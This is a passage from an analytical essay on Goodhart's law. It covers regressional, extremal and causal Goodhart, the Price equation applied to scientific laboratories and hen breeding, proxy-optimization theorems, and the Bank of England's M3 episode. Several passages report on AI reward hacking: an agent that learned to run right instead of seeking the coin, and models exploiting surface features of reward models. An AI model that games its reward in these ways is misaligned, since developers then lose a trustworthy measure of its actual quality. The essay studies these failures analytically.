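If the tails are light, regressional Goodhart in its basic form cannot explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the goal, because the features that inflate a text's reward score may also make the text worse. They also allow that better searches would find heavy tails, or that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, had heavier tails than the open models. On their preferred explanation, quality falls because of how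 optimization changes the answers, which a model of independent noise leaves out.

In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis study the distribution of success among American scientists competing for federal grants, Olympic athletes and Second World War fighter pilots. They describe heavy-tailed success as common in human competition, but note that it may reflect either runaway advantage or skill that had a fair chance to accumulate. These explanations have opposite consequences for how institutions select people. If a few scientists are many times as productive as the rest, the heavy tail is in the goal, and by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results a higher score is more trustworthy. If early grants merely attract later ones, the heavy tail is in the error. We can't tell the two explanations apart from a list of awards without an independent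 measure of merit.

Regressional Goodhart is therefore a mechanism that schools and language models share, but it occurs wherever people select on a noisy measure. An AI developer can already predict from the formula that top-scoring answers will fall short of their scores, so a history of disappointing scholarship winners adds little. The developer also needs to know whether quality will start to fall. That depends on the tails of the reward model's errors and on how those errors vary with quality, neither of which can be learned from school records.

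The reading test and the reward model also differ in whether measuring again produces a new error, which can be seen without measuring any tails. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated an industry of 50 firms, half of them skilled at the start. In each period, new firms replaced the 10% with the lowest performance. When luck was heavy-tailed and each firm kept its initial luck, the share of skilled firms rose and then sank back towards half. When every firm drew new luck each period, with equally heavy tails, the share kept rising. A pupil who sits the reading test again next year gets a new draw of luck, but a reward model that overrates an answer will normally give it the same score every time. The developer can only catch that mistake with a second measure that makes different mistakes.

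## Repeated selection that changes a population: research practices and laying hens

Selection changes a population over many generations when those selected pass on their traits or methods. A laboratory that publishes a lot trains more students, some of whom start their own laboratories using the same methods. A hen that lays well becomes the mother of part of the next flock. Awarding scholarships on a noisy test, by contrast, does not change the pupils. When selection does change the population, the outcome it was meant to improve can become far worse than it was at the start, though nobody intends this.

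### When selection lowers the goal

Suppose half the laboratories in a field are careful, and 80% of their published findings are true. The other half are hasty, and 50% of theirs are true, so the average across laboratories is 65%. Over a decade, each careful laboratory leaves one successor and each hasty one leaves 1.5 on average, and the successors use the same methods. Hasty laboratories now make up 60% of the field, and the average has dropped to 62%, though no laboratory has changed its methods.

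The Robertson–Price identity, named after the geneticists Alan Robertson and George Price, gives the size of the drop. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let the fitness w be the number of successors a laboratory leaves. A type's new share of the population is its old share times w, divided by the mean of w. The new average of the goal G is therefore E(wG) divided by the mean of w, and subtracting the old average leaves

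change in mean G = Cov(w, G) / mean w

In the example, dividing the covariance of −3.75 by the mean fitness of 1.25 gives the drop of three points. If copying is faithful, selecting on a proxy lowers the average of the goal only when this covariance is negative, that is, when the cases that leave more successors tend to be worse.

If the error in a score is independent of the goal, and a higher score never means fewer successors, a better laboratory can expect at least as many successors as a worse one, however heavy the tails of the error. This is why heavy-tailed luck only brought the expected goal back to the population average. Selection can push it below that average only if the proxy rewards something associated with a lower goal value.

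When copying is imperfect, Price's full equation adds a term for the difference ΔG between a laboratory and its successors:

change in mean G = Cov(w, G) / mean w + E(w · ΔG) / mean w

The covariance measures changes in the mix of laboratories, and the added term measures changes within the laboratories themselves. The equation is exact for any two populations, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. Critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank replies that he had called it one himself, and that it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. He also grants that the general form of the equation is not enough to follow a population through many rounds. In the example, the average approaches 50% and then stays there, because almost every laboratory is hasty by then, and it can fall further only if someone comes up with worse methods.

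### Laboratories that inherit their methods

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) used a simulation of 100 laboratories to show that worse methods can arise by accident even if every scientist is honest. Each laboratory has an effort level between 1 and 100, which represents everything it does to avoid false positives. Effort takes time, so a laboratory starts a study in a given time step with probability 1 − 0.2 · log₁₀(effort). One in ten new hypotheses is true. In the main runs, a laboratory confirms a true hypothesis 80% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one with probability 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 · effort). Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

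After each step the program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most credit from publications founds a new laboratory. The new one inherits its parent's effort, except that once in a hundred times the value shifts at random, typically by about a point. All laboratories start at an effort of 75. The formulas imply the following output for one laboratory over 100 steps, leaving replications aside:

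| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |

Less effort always means more papers, so the covariance between fitness and effort is negative at every level of effort. The random shifts raised effort as often as they lowered it, but laboratories with lower effort left more successors, so average effort fell towards the bottom of the scale.

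Whether this does net harm depends on the goal. The share of published findings that are true falls from 64% to 12%, which is a severe loss if the goal is a literature people can trust. But each laboratory also publishes more true findings, 8 instead of 5. That would benefit a reader who could tell true findings from false ones without effort. Real readers can't do that, so Smaldino and McElreath reasonably use the rate of false discoveries as their measure.

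They also tried replication as a remedy. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit given for a new finding, and in some runs half of all studies were replications. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. In a simpler version with only careful and careless laboratories, enough replication gave the careful ones more credit on average. But the laboratories with the most credit were still careless ones that had escaped a failed replication. Since only the laboratory with the most credit out of ten founds a successor, the higher average did little to help careful laboratories spread.

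Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023, *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*) rewrote the program from its published description and found the same decline in effort, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Evidence that this decline happened in real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite five decades of complaints. Such low power fits a career system that favours low-effort studies, but in the model methods get worse, whereas measured power stayed flat. Power may have reached its floor before 1960, but these reviews don't cover earlier papers.

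### Hens in shared cages

Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can reduce a flock's output even though, unlike a false published finding, every egg counted is real. Hens share cages and may peck or even cannibalize each other. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) explains that hens with good genes for their own survival may also be more aggressive. A hen's genetic value to the flock is her effect on her own output plus her effect on each cage-mate multiplied by the number of cage-mates. If her genes add ten eggs to her own total but reduce the total of each of eleven cage-mates by one, breeding from her loses the flock one egg, whereas it would gain nine if she had only one cage-mate.

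Write D for a hen's genetic effect on her own output and S for her effect on each cage-mate. If the n hens in a cage are unrelated, the covariance between a hen's own record and her value to the flock is

Var(D) + (n − 1) · Cov(D, S)

Breeding from the best layers therefore backfires only if the covariance between D and S is negative enough. In a cage of twelve, Cov(D, S) must be below −Var(D)/11. Selecting whole cages by average output acts on both effects, so in theory it cannot backfire, but it works efficiently only if the hens in a cage are related.

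Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed each White Leghorn sire's daughters together and kept or rejected the whole family. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens housed alone. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and output rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed. At the old rate of laying, longer survival by itself would have raised output to about 181 eggs, so most of the gain came from hens living longer.

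Writers often present these figures alongside the claim that breeding from the most productive hens can lower total output, which the experiment did not test. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2023), for example, cites them just after making that claim. Muir did not select individual hens in any line, and his unselected hens lived in single cages, so the experiment shows that selecting families worked but not what selecting individuals would have done. Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behaviour of the family-selected hens with that of a commercial strain in cages of twelve, but the two strains differed in ancestry as well as in how breeders had selected them.

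*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarizes an experiment that directly compared two ways of selecting Japanese quail for body weight. Breeders selected one line using only each bird's effect on itself, and another using its effects on group-mates as well. After 23 rounds, the second line had gained about half a gram per hatch, while the first had gained nothing and its mortality had risen. This is evidence that individual selection can fail to improve a trait and can raise mortality, but not that it lowers the trait it targets. Ellen and colleagues cite an example of such a decline in flour beetles, where selecting individuals for larger populations produced smaller ones.

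Tiokhin and colleagues propose that universities and funders likewise reward groups of researchers. This could reduce harm inside the group, such as neglected students or withheld advice, but it would do less about false findings, which mostly harm readers elsewhere. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories already succeed or fail as groups, and their methods still deteriorate. A team's publication count is also only a proxy, unlike a cage's egg count, which is close to the farmer's actual goal.

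### Did the individuals change, or only the mix?

Poor methods could also spread because researchers adopt them on purpose. Smaldino and McElreath suspect that both processes occur, but call the evidence for telling them apart "really insufficient". Price's equation suggests what evidence to look for.

Suppose a government begins to pay laboratories for each paper they publish. At the start, half of the laboratories use samples of 60 people and half use samples of 40. Ten years later, the average sample has dropped from 50 to 44, and an investigator traces each laboratory and its successors to find out why. Selection accounts for the whole drop if none of them has changed its sample size and the laboratories with large samples have shrunk to a fifth of the field. It accounts for none of the drop if the two groups are still equally common and every laboratory has cut its samples by six people.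 The effect of laboratories that arrive from elsewhere is counted separately, as their share of the field times the difference between their average sample size and the original average of 50.

Laboratories that start gaming the count must change their practices, but such a change does not prove gaming, since researchers may have copied a famous colleague in good faith. A change in the mix of laboratories does not rule out gaming either, because those that survived may have been gaming the count all along.

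Timing can help show whether individuals changed their behavior or selection changed the population. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, models both processes together. Individuals adjust their effort at every step, while practices evolve more slowly as winners' offspring replace losers. If samples shrink in the month the government announces the payments, before any laboratory has closed, selection cannot be the cause. The speed of recovery after the payments end would also be informative, because people who cut their samples for money can go back to larger ones at once, while a field that has lost its careful laboratories has few left to learn from.

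Even complete records are easy to misread. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, the average share of studies that were replications rose from 1% to about 8%, and they attributed the small rise to weak selection. Kohrt and colleagues found a coding error that had kept this trait from affecting a laboratory's success at all. The average rose because the trait could not go below zero, so the program cut random decreases short but not random increases. The whole rise therefore belonged to the ΔG term. With the error corrected, the replication share climbed to nearly 100% and then fell, and effort still collapsed.

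### Training adjusts one system

Training an AI system also strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not anyone wanted it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Both behaviours earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour the one the developers intended.

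The Robertson–Price identity applies if we treat a model's possible answers to a prompt as the population and their probabilities as shares of it. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. Average quality then changes at the rate Cov(reward, quality), taken over the model's current answers. Average quality peaks when this covariance reaches zero and declines once it is negative. A developer could estimate the covariance by having people judge a sample of the model's answers during training.

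Real training follows this only roughly. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some reinforcement-learning methods take this form. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses it as an idealization but says that standard updates do not literally follow it. All of a model's answers depend on the same adjustable values, so making one answer more likely also changes others, including answers to unrelated prompts.

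Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both natural selection and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment behind most AI training, from the Price equation. If the members of a population become nearly identical, the slope that gradient descent follows replaces the population's covariances in the equation. But Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The equation fits any change in an average, so the fact that it fits both laboratories and language models is weak evidence that they go wrong in the same way.

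In both science and model training, a goal can deteriorate without anyone intending it, through variations that arise without regard to the goal. The sampling of answers in training is blind in much the same way as the random shifts in effort, at least if the model is not reasoning about how to please its grader. But success spreads differently. A scientific field changes as new laboratories replace old ones, which can take decades, and methods that disappear may be hard to recover. Training changes a single system thousands of times in a row, and the developer can save earlier versions and return to them.

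The difference also undermines the test for gaming. A model in training is one individual whose conduct changes, so the test could not rule out gaming even for the program that ran to the right. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, splits every update into a part that reweights designs the system already produces and a part that moves it towards new ones. It uses the ratio between the two as a warning sign of reward hacking. That ratio can show where a behaviour came from, but not whether the system is gaming, because a system can find a new exploit or repeat an old one without intending to.

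## Pushing a measure past its tested range and neglecting what it leaves out

People usually come to trust a measure by comparing it with the goal in ordinary cases. Optimization then produces unusual cases, such as a chatbot answer longer than any that human judges have compared. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between measure and goal fails in such cases. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this may happen because the regulator's model of the relation was too simple or because the relation itself changes beyond some point.

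### Oversimplified models and changes of regime

An oversimplified model can fit ordinary cases well because the terms it leaves out are small there. Manheim and Garrabrant's example from machine learning is a program that fits a simple curve to a more complicated relation. Suppose an answer's quality is L − 0.1·L³, where L is its length in hundreds of words, and the developer has data only on answers of up to 50 words. In that range the cubic term subtracts at most 0.0125, so a straight line fits almost perfectly. The line predicts a quality of about 2.9 for a 300-word answer, but the true figure is 0.3. Quality peaks at 1.2, at about 183 words.

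A health ministry could make the same mistake with clinics. Suppose it wants prompt treatment without waste, and rewards each clinic for the share of the doctor's time spent with patients. In the simplest model of a queue for one doctor, a patient's average time at the clinic equals the average length of a consultation divided by the share of time the doctor is free. With ten-minute consultations, the average visit lasts 20 minutes when the doctor is busy half the time, 25 minutes at 60%, and 33 minutes at 70%. If the ministry had seen only clinics in this range and extended a straight line from them, it would expect visits of about 50 minutes at 95%, whereas the model gives 200 minutes.

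The ministry's own figures contained a warning, because going from 50% to 60% added five minutes and going from 60% to 70% added eight. In principle, a closer look at old data can expose an oversimplified model. It is much less help with a change of regime, where the regulator's formula is right for the tested range but a different one applies outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their design allows. An insurer that predicts storm damage from gauge readings would underestimate the damage from the worst storms, even if its formula worked well for the others.

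The stock institutional example is the Soviet nail factory. A commenter on a blog post by Karwowski and colleagues says that factories rewarded for the number of nails they produced made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. While all factories made nails of ordinary sizes, the count was a fair guide to how useful their output was, but once they switched to tiny nails, planners could learn almost nothing from it. The commenter gives no evidence that this happened. If it did, the factories were also gaming the measure, so the example does not isolate the change of regime as neatly as the wind gauge does.

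*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 0.6 times the answer's true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
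| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Over the model's ordinary output, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, which would satisfy most developers. But the bad answer has the highest reward. With best-of-n sampling, average acceptability rises from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 for the best of four, because the good answer has a higher reward than the mediocre one. It then falls to 0.73 for the best of 20 and 0.47 for the best of 100, because larger samples are more likely to include the bad answer. A developer who inspected 20 answers beforehand would have a two-in-three chance of not seeing the bad one.

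According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, something similar happens in real training. Strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores those answers mostly on superficial features.

Such a breakdown can be hard to distinguish from a proxy that was never any good. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained in legal reasoning with a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scorings, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The proxy was clearly too simple, but the correlation between the two rewards hovered around zero during training, so it is doubtful that there was a working relation for optimization to break. John and colleagues would call this open failure.

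### What happens to the features a proxy ignores

A proxy can also measure one part of the goal correctly at every level and ignore the rest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled this problem mathematically. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that economists know a related problem from contracts with employees whose actions are hard to observe.

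In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, and each feature has a minimum value. The goal rises with every feature. The proxy rises with only some of them and does not depend on the rest. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them, so only some states are feasible. An optimizer moves through the feasible states and brings the proxy as close as one likes to its highest possible value.

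Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If an ignored feature were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not already have been at its highest value.

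Their example is a website that recommends content, whose designers care about the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The example represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the features' squares at 100. Suppose no feature can fall below zero, and the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The designers then optimize for revenue and engagement alone. If the site shifts attention evenly, the total rises to 20, when all four features are at 5, and then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are at about 7 and the other two are at zero.

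Driving a feature to its minimum is not always bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result of their first theorem "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose the goal is x + 2y, where x and y are nonnegative and add up to at most 5. A unit of y always adds twice as much as a unit of x, so maximizing y alone reduces x to zero and still gives the highest possible total.

To guarantee harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition, which the philosopher Sven Neth calls Compactness in *Against Proxy Optimization*. It requires that, for any level of the goal, the set of states that are at least that good and that the cost function allows is closed and bounded, setting aside the features' minimums. Loosely, anyone who goes far enough in any direction will either run out of resources or drop below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that Compactness holds if and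 only if maximizing any incomplete proxy will push the goal down to any chosen level, provided that an ignored feature can fall far enough.

### Neth's objections and his replacements

Neth, whose paper is forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. He uses a world with two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and a state is affordable if

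2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing x drives y to zero. That leaves 2^x ≤ 19, so x stops at about 4.25, which is also the total. Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. The table is based on the assumption that the optimizer uses all idle resources before sacrificing y.

| Start | Total at the start | Highest total on the way | Total at the end |
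|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Compactness holds in both rows, but only the first ends in net harm, so compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee it. Under the theorem, disaster follows if y can fall far enough, but here y can't fall below zero. If the minimum were −5, the total would end at about −0.7 from either start. The second row still shows a severe reversal, since y falls by two points as x gains its last quarter of a point. An observer who compared only the start with the end would miss this and report a small gain.

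Compactness is too strong because it excludes any goal that has a worst possible level. Neth rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. The best state stays the same, and maximizing x still leads to the same corner. But every state now scores above zero, so y can be made as low as one likes without the score dropping below zero, and Compactness fails. Because relabeling the scale is enough to make the condition fail, it has probably missed the cause of the problem.

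He proposes two conditions in its place:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state where the goal is at its highest, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: at the start, some ignored feature is above its minimum, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy can't produce the best outcome, because it drives all the ignored features to their minimums. Some possible gains are therefore lost, but the result may still be no worse than the starting state. Actual Balance guarantees net harm in the long run. In Neth's example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting state, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). The best state without any y is worth 4.25, which is less than the 6 that (3, 3) is worth but more than the 4 that the other starting state is worth. Neither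 condition requires a precise scale for the goal. Actual Balance requires only that we can say which of two states is better.

Neth also defines two kinds of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible value of the goal minus its value at the proxy's optimum, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40. Actual proxy loss is the goal's starting value minus the same final value, which gives 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Ideal proxy loss is a guide to the value of better measurement. Finding out and maximizing the true goal is worthwhile if the resources required are worth less than 2.40.

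His institutional case is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. This may improve its research at first, but later its members neglect significance and originality, which nobody counts, and publish many variations of the same paper. Actual Balance here means that a department whose work has no significance is worse than today's department, however much it publishes. Most academics would probably accept that. It is much less obvious that a real department would ever go so far, and Actual Balance doesn't cover that step, which rests on the assumption about the optimizer.

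### Why the true reward can turn down in reinforcement learning

Karwowski and colleagues found that reversals can happen without an ignored feature or a change in how the proxy relates to the goal. They study agents that repeatedly choose actions in small artificial worlds. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. The proxy rises steadily in one direction through this solid, and the true reward rises steadily in another. The angle between the two directions measures how far the proxy is from the goal.

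The argument works in two dimensions, so a walker in a field can illustrate it. The proxy measures how far the walker has gone east, and the true reward measures how far the walker has gone in a direction 50 degrees north of east. Each metre due east therefore adds 1 to the proxy and 0.64 to the true reward. Then the walker reaches a fence and can get further east only by following it in a direction 60 degrees south of east. Each metre along the fence still adds 0.5 to the proxy, but it lowers the true reward by 0.34. If the true reward had instead pointed 50 degrees south of east, it would have risen by 0.98 per metre along the fence, and someone who sees only the proxy cannot tell these two cases apart.

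Each time the walker meets another side of the solid, its path bends further from the direction of the proxy, so proxy gains shrink and the true reward becomes more likely to fall. Karwowski and colleagues therefore expect reversals to become more likely as optimization pressure increases, and less likely when the proxy is close to the goal.

Their early-stopping rule turns this into a test. The developer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin(θ) times the gain available in open ground. In the field example, a θ of 50 degrees gives a threshold of 0.77, so the walker stops at the fence, where the gain is only 0.5. A θ of 20 degrees gives a threshold of 0.34, so the walker can safely go on.

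They tested the theory on grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and worlds with random transitions. Each run used ten proxies, made by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in different proportions. The experiment produced 30,400 data points, which are the source of the 19.3% figure for reversals. More distant proxies produced larger drops in the true reward, with a correlation of 0.29, and the true reward tended to peak earlier. The number of situations in the world made no significant difference.

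The stopping rule prevented every reversal, but on average it gave up between 10% of the true reward, in the random worlds, and 44%, in the worlds with a cliff. Even among runs that did have a reversal, the line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to their results implies that stopping helped on average only when the drop exceeded about 0.21 on their scale from 0 to 1, and most drops were much smaller. They recommend the rule for situations in which avoiding a reversal matters more than performance.

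The commenter who brought up the nail factories objects that the rule assumes the hard part is already solved, because a limit on the angle means the proxy is roughly right everywhere. In the familiar stories, the proxy is no longer even roughly right once people start making tiny nails. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the developer's limit is too low. Another commenter doubts that training a language model resembles this kind of steady climb, so the geometry may not explain the reversals that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. But it does show that a reversal is possible even when the relation between proxy and goal never changes, because the optimizer can go no further in its original direction.

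### Which assumptions institutions meet

A fixed budget is the easiest assumption to defend. A school week has a set number of hours, so an hour of test practice replaces an hour of something else. But schools also have slack, and a ministry may spend more on a school whose marks improve. As long as some resources are idle, the proxy can rise without reducing anything else, as in the move from (2, 2) to (4, 2) in Neth's example. In AI training, arithmetic fixes part of the budget. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt must add up to one, so a model that gives one kind of answer more often must give others less often.

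Strict trade-offs are harder to find. The theorem requires that lowering an ignored feature always frees something that can raise the proxy. One of the 2020 conference reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work". For example, a head teacher who abolishes lunch gains an hour for test practice, but hungry pupils get lower marks, so the school will protect lunch even if the ministry never measures it. The features at risk are those that take resources away from raising the proxy and contribute little to it, such as music lessons in a school that the ministry judges on reading. Similarly, if a language model's accurate answers tend to score well, training should preserve accuracy to that extent, even if the reward doesn't measure it directly.

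The assumption that the optimizer reaches the limit is least likely to hold in institutions. Teachers care about subjects that nobody tests, parents complain, and ministers change the measure after an election. Laws can also raise the minimum. If a rule in Neth's example kept y at 2 or above, maximizing x would end at (4, 2). The total there is 6, the same as at a starting point of (3, 3) and higher than the 4 at (2, 2). Enforcing such a rule requires measuring y only well enough to notice when it falls below 2.

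A training process can get close to the limit much faster. In *Better Call Reward*, training ran for fewer than 500 steps, and by the end almost every answer scored close to 1.0 on one surface measure that depended mostly on length. Developers have to choose to hold training back, with a KL penalty or by stopping early, whereas teachers and parents at a school resist without anyone planning it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either holding the ignored features constant or repeatedly replacing the proxy so that it covers the features that matter most at the time. Another conference reviewer pointed out that the first remedy can backfire in a changing world, because an agent that must keep a growing tree at the same height will have to keep cutting it. Neth objects that the second requires measuring every feature and its importance, and someone who could do that would have little need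 for a proxy. He prefers to optimize until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the goal is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to judge when harm takes years to appear or has other possible causes.

None of these theorems about ignored features predicts how quickly harm will come. Neth emphasizes that his results concern the long run, and that predicting speed would require stronger assumptions about the optimizer's path. If music lessons shrink over ten years of reading tests, that supports the idea that pressure on a proxy takes resources away from whatever the proxy leaves out. But an AI developer could not use that idea to work out how many training steps are safe.

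## When acting on an indicator breaks what made it informative

A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. This is causal Goodhart, and it can make a proxy misleading even at ordinary values, because what matters is how the value came about. The forum post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* describes the usual mistake as changing one quantity and expecting another to follow as it did in past data. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a regulator can understand the relation correctly and still break it. A company that fills a windy valley with windmills slows the wind there, so the wind-speed model it used to choose the site no longer holds, even if it was accurate before.

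### Three places to intervene

The damage to an indicator depends on where the regulator intervenes. Suppose a large vocabulary helps children both to read well and to score well on the ministry's test, so that it is a shared cause of the goal (reading) and the proxy (test marks). If vocabulary contributes a variance of 1 to each, and unrelated factors add a variance of 0.5 to each, the correlation between marks and reading is 0.67. The ministry then pays for intensive lessons that bring every child's vocabulary to two points above the old average. Marks and reading both rise by two points on average, but the correlation falls to zero because only the unrelated factors still differ from child to child. The policy has worked very well, but the ministry can no longer use the test to identify its best readers.

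A second possibility is that the regulator acts on an intermediary, a link in the causal chain from goal to proxy. Perhaps good readers get higher marks only because they finish the test within the hour. If the ministry abolishes the time limit, everyone finishes and marks go up, but nobody reads better and the marks no longer depend on reading ability. Someone can also set the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters the marks. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as causal if the teacher is the regulator and as adversarial if the teacher is an agent with other aims.

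The ministry will also find no correlation between marks and reading if it tests only a selected group of children who already have equal vocabularies. Manheim and Garrabrant do not class this as causal Goodhart, because nobody's vocabulary has changed. The test still works for the children the ministry left out, whereas the lessons have changed the relation for everyone.

### How Britain lost its guide to the money supply

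Goodhart's own case began with a relation the Bank of England had only just measured. After Britain devalued the pound in 1967, it needed support from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which set limits on credit. IMF officials calculated these limits by putting forecasts of income and interest rates into an equation for the demand for money (the amount people want to hold). This method relied on a fairly stable relation between money and income, as the Bank later acknowledged in *Setting monetary objectives*. Many British economists doubted that such a relation existed, so the Bank asked Goodhart to check.

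In *The importance of money* (1970), Goodhart and Crockett found a fairly stable relation for two measures of money, M1 and M3. M1 was roughly cash and current accounts, and M3 added deposits that paid interest. The Bank preferred M3 because it could trace changes in M3 to changes in bank lending.

The Bank also used the result to argue for reform. The government had limited bank lending almost continuously since 1939, and the main banks had a cartel that fixed their interest rates. The Bank reasoned that if the demand for money was stable and responded to interest rates, it could control money through interest rates without the limits. Goodhart (2014) recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that the Bank also told the Treasury that he and Crockett had found no effect on M3 when governments imposed lending limits, so it saw no reason to expect one when the government lifted them. The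 limits and the cartel both ended in September 1971.

In February 1971 Goodhart had warned colleagues that M3 would be misleading after such a change, and advised them to watch M1 and to consider keeping the power to cap deposit rates. The paper that went to the Treasury toned down the advice about M1 and left out the suggestion about deposit rates.

M3 then grew much faster than the equations predicted. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, the Bank economist Graham Hacche fitted new equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The M1 equation made only two errors that large. For companies' holdings of M3, the error in the third quarter of 1973 exceeded 11%.

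Data from before the reform could not show what would happen if the gap between banks' loan and deposit rates changed, because the cartel had kept that gap constant. Hacche added deposit rates to the equations for the earlier period and found no significant effect. After the reform, banks competed for customers by paying more on deposits while keeping loans cheap. At times a company could make a profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money, which increased both lending and M3 without anyone spending more. When Hacche added the new market rate on large deposits for the period after 1971, the growth of M3 became easier to explain.

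Goodhart believes that much of the increase in M3 was artificial, though he accepts that there was also a real boom and that policy was too weak. At the end of 1973 he designed a scheme nicknamed the corset, which penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Growth in M3 slowed quickly. But inflation later exceeded 25%, and monetarists, who believed that the money supply drives inflation, concluded that the surge in M3 had been a true warning. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart writes that the episode strengthened their conviction that M3 was the measure to watch.

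The relation between M3 and national income failed again a few years later. The Conservative government elected in 1979 made a target for M3 the centre of its economic strategy, although the Bank had warned that the relation was not reliable enough. By then the corset had pushed some lending into channels that M3 did not count. The government abolished controls on moving money abroad in October 1979, which made the corset easy to avoid, and removed the corset the following summer. The Bank expected the hidden lending to return and raise M3 by a little over 2% in a month, but M3 rose by nearly 5%. It kept growing fast in the early 1980s, but national income did not surge, and inflation fell at about the rate the government had wanted. Ministers retreated to watching several measures.

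### Targeting or deregulation?

In Britain, the M3 equation began to fail in late 1971, before M3 became a target. The chancellor, Denis Healey, announced the target in July 1976, as the book chapter *The 1981 Budget* records. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives the usual version of this history, which reverses the order and has Goodhart responding to monetary measures that broke down after central banks had adopted them as targets.

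Deregulation explains the first failure well. M1 and M3 both measured money in the same economy, through the same boom and oil shock, but only M3 included the interest-bearing deposits that banks had begun to compete for. Goodhart's phrase about pressure "for control purposes" still fits in a looser sense, because the Bank gave up lending limits partly in the belief that it could use the relation to guide policy instead.

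Control is more to blame for the second failure. The corset held down the deposits counted in M3 while some of the lending continued elsewhere, which comes close to setting the proxy directly. The jump in 1980 reversed that distortion. But Britain adopted a formal target, ended the corset and ended exchange controls within about a year, so we cannot tell from the British figures alone which of these changes kept M3 from tracking income afterwards.

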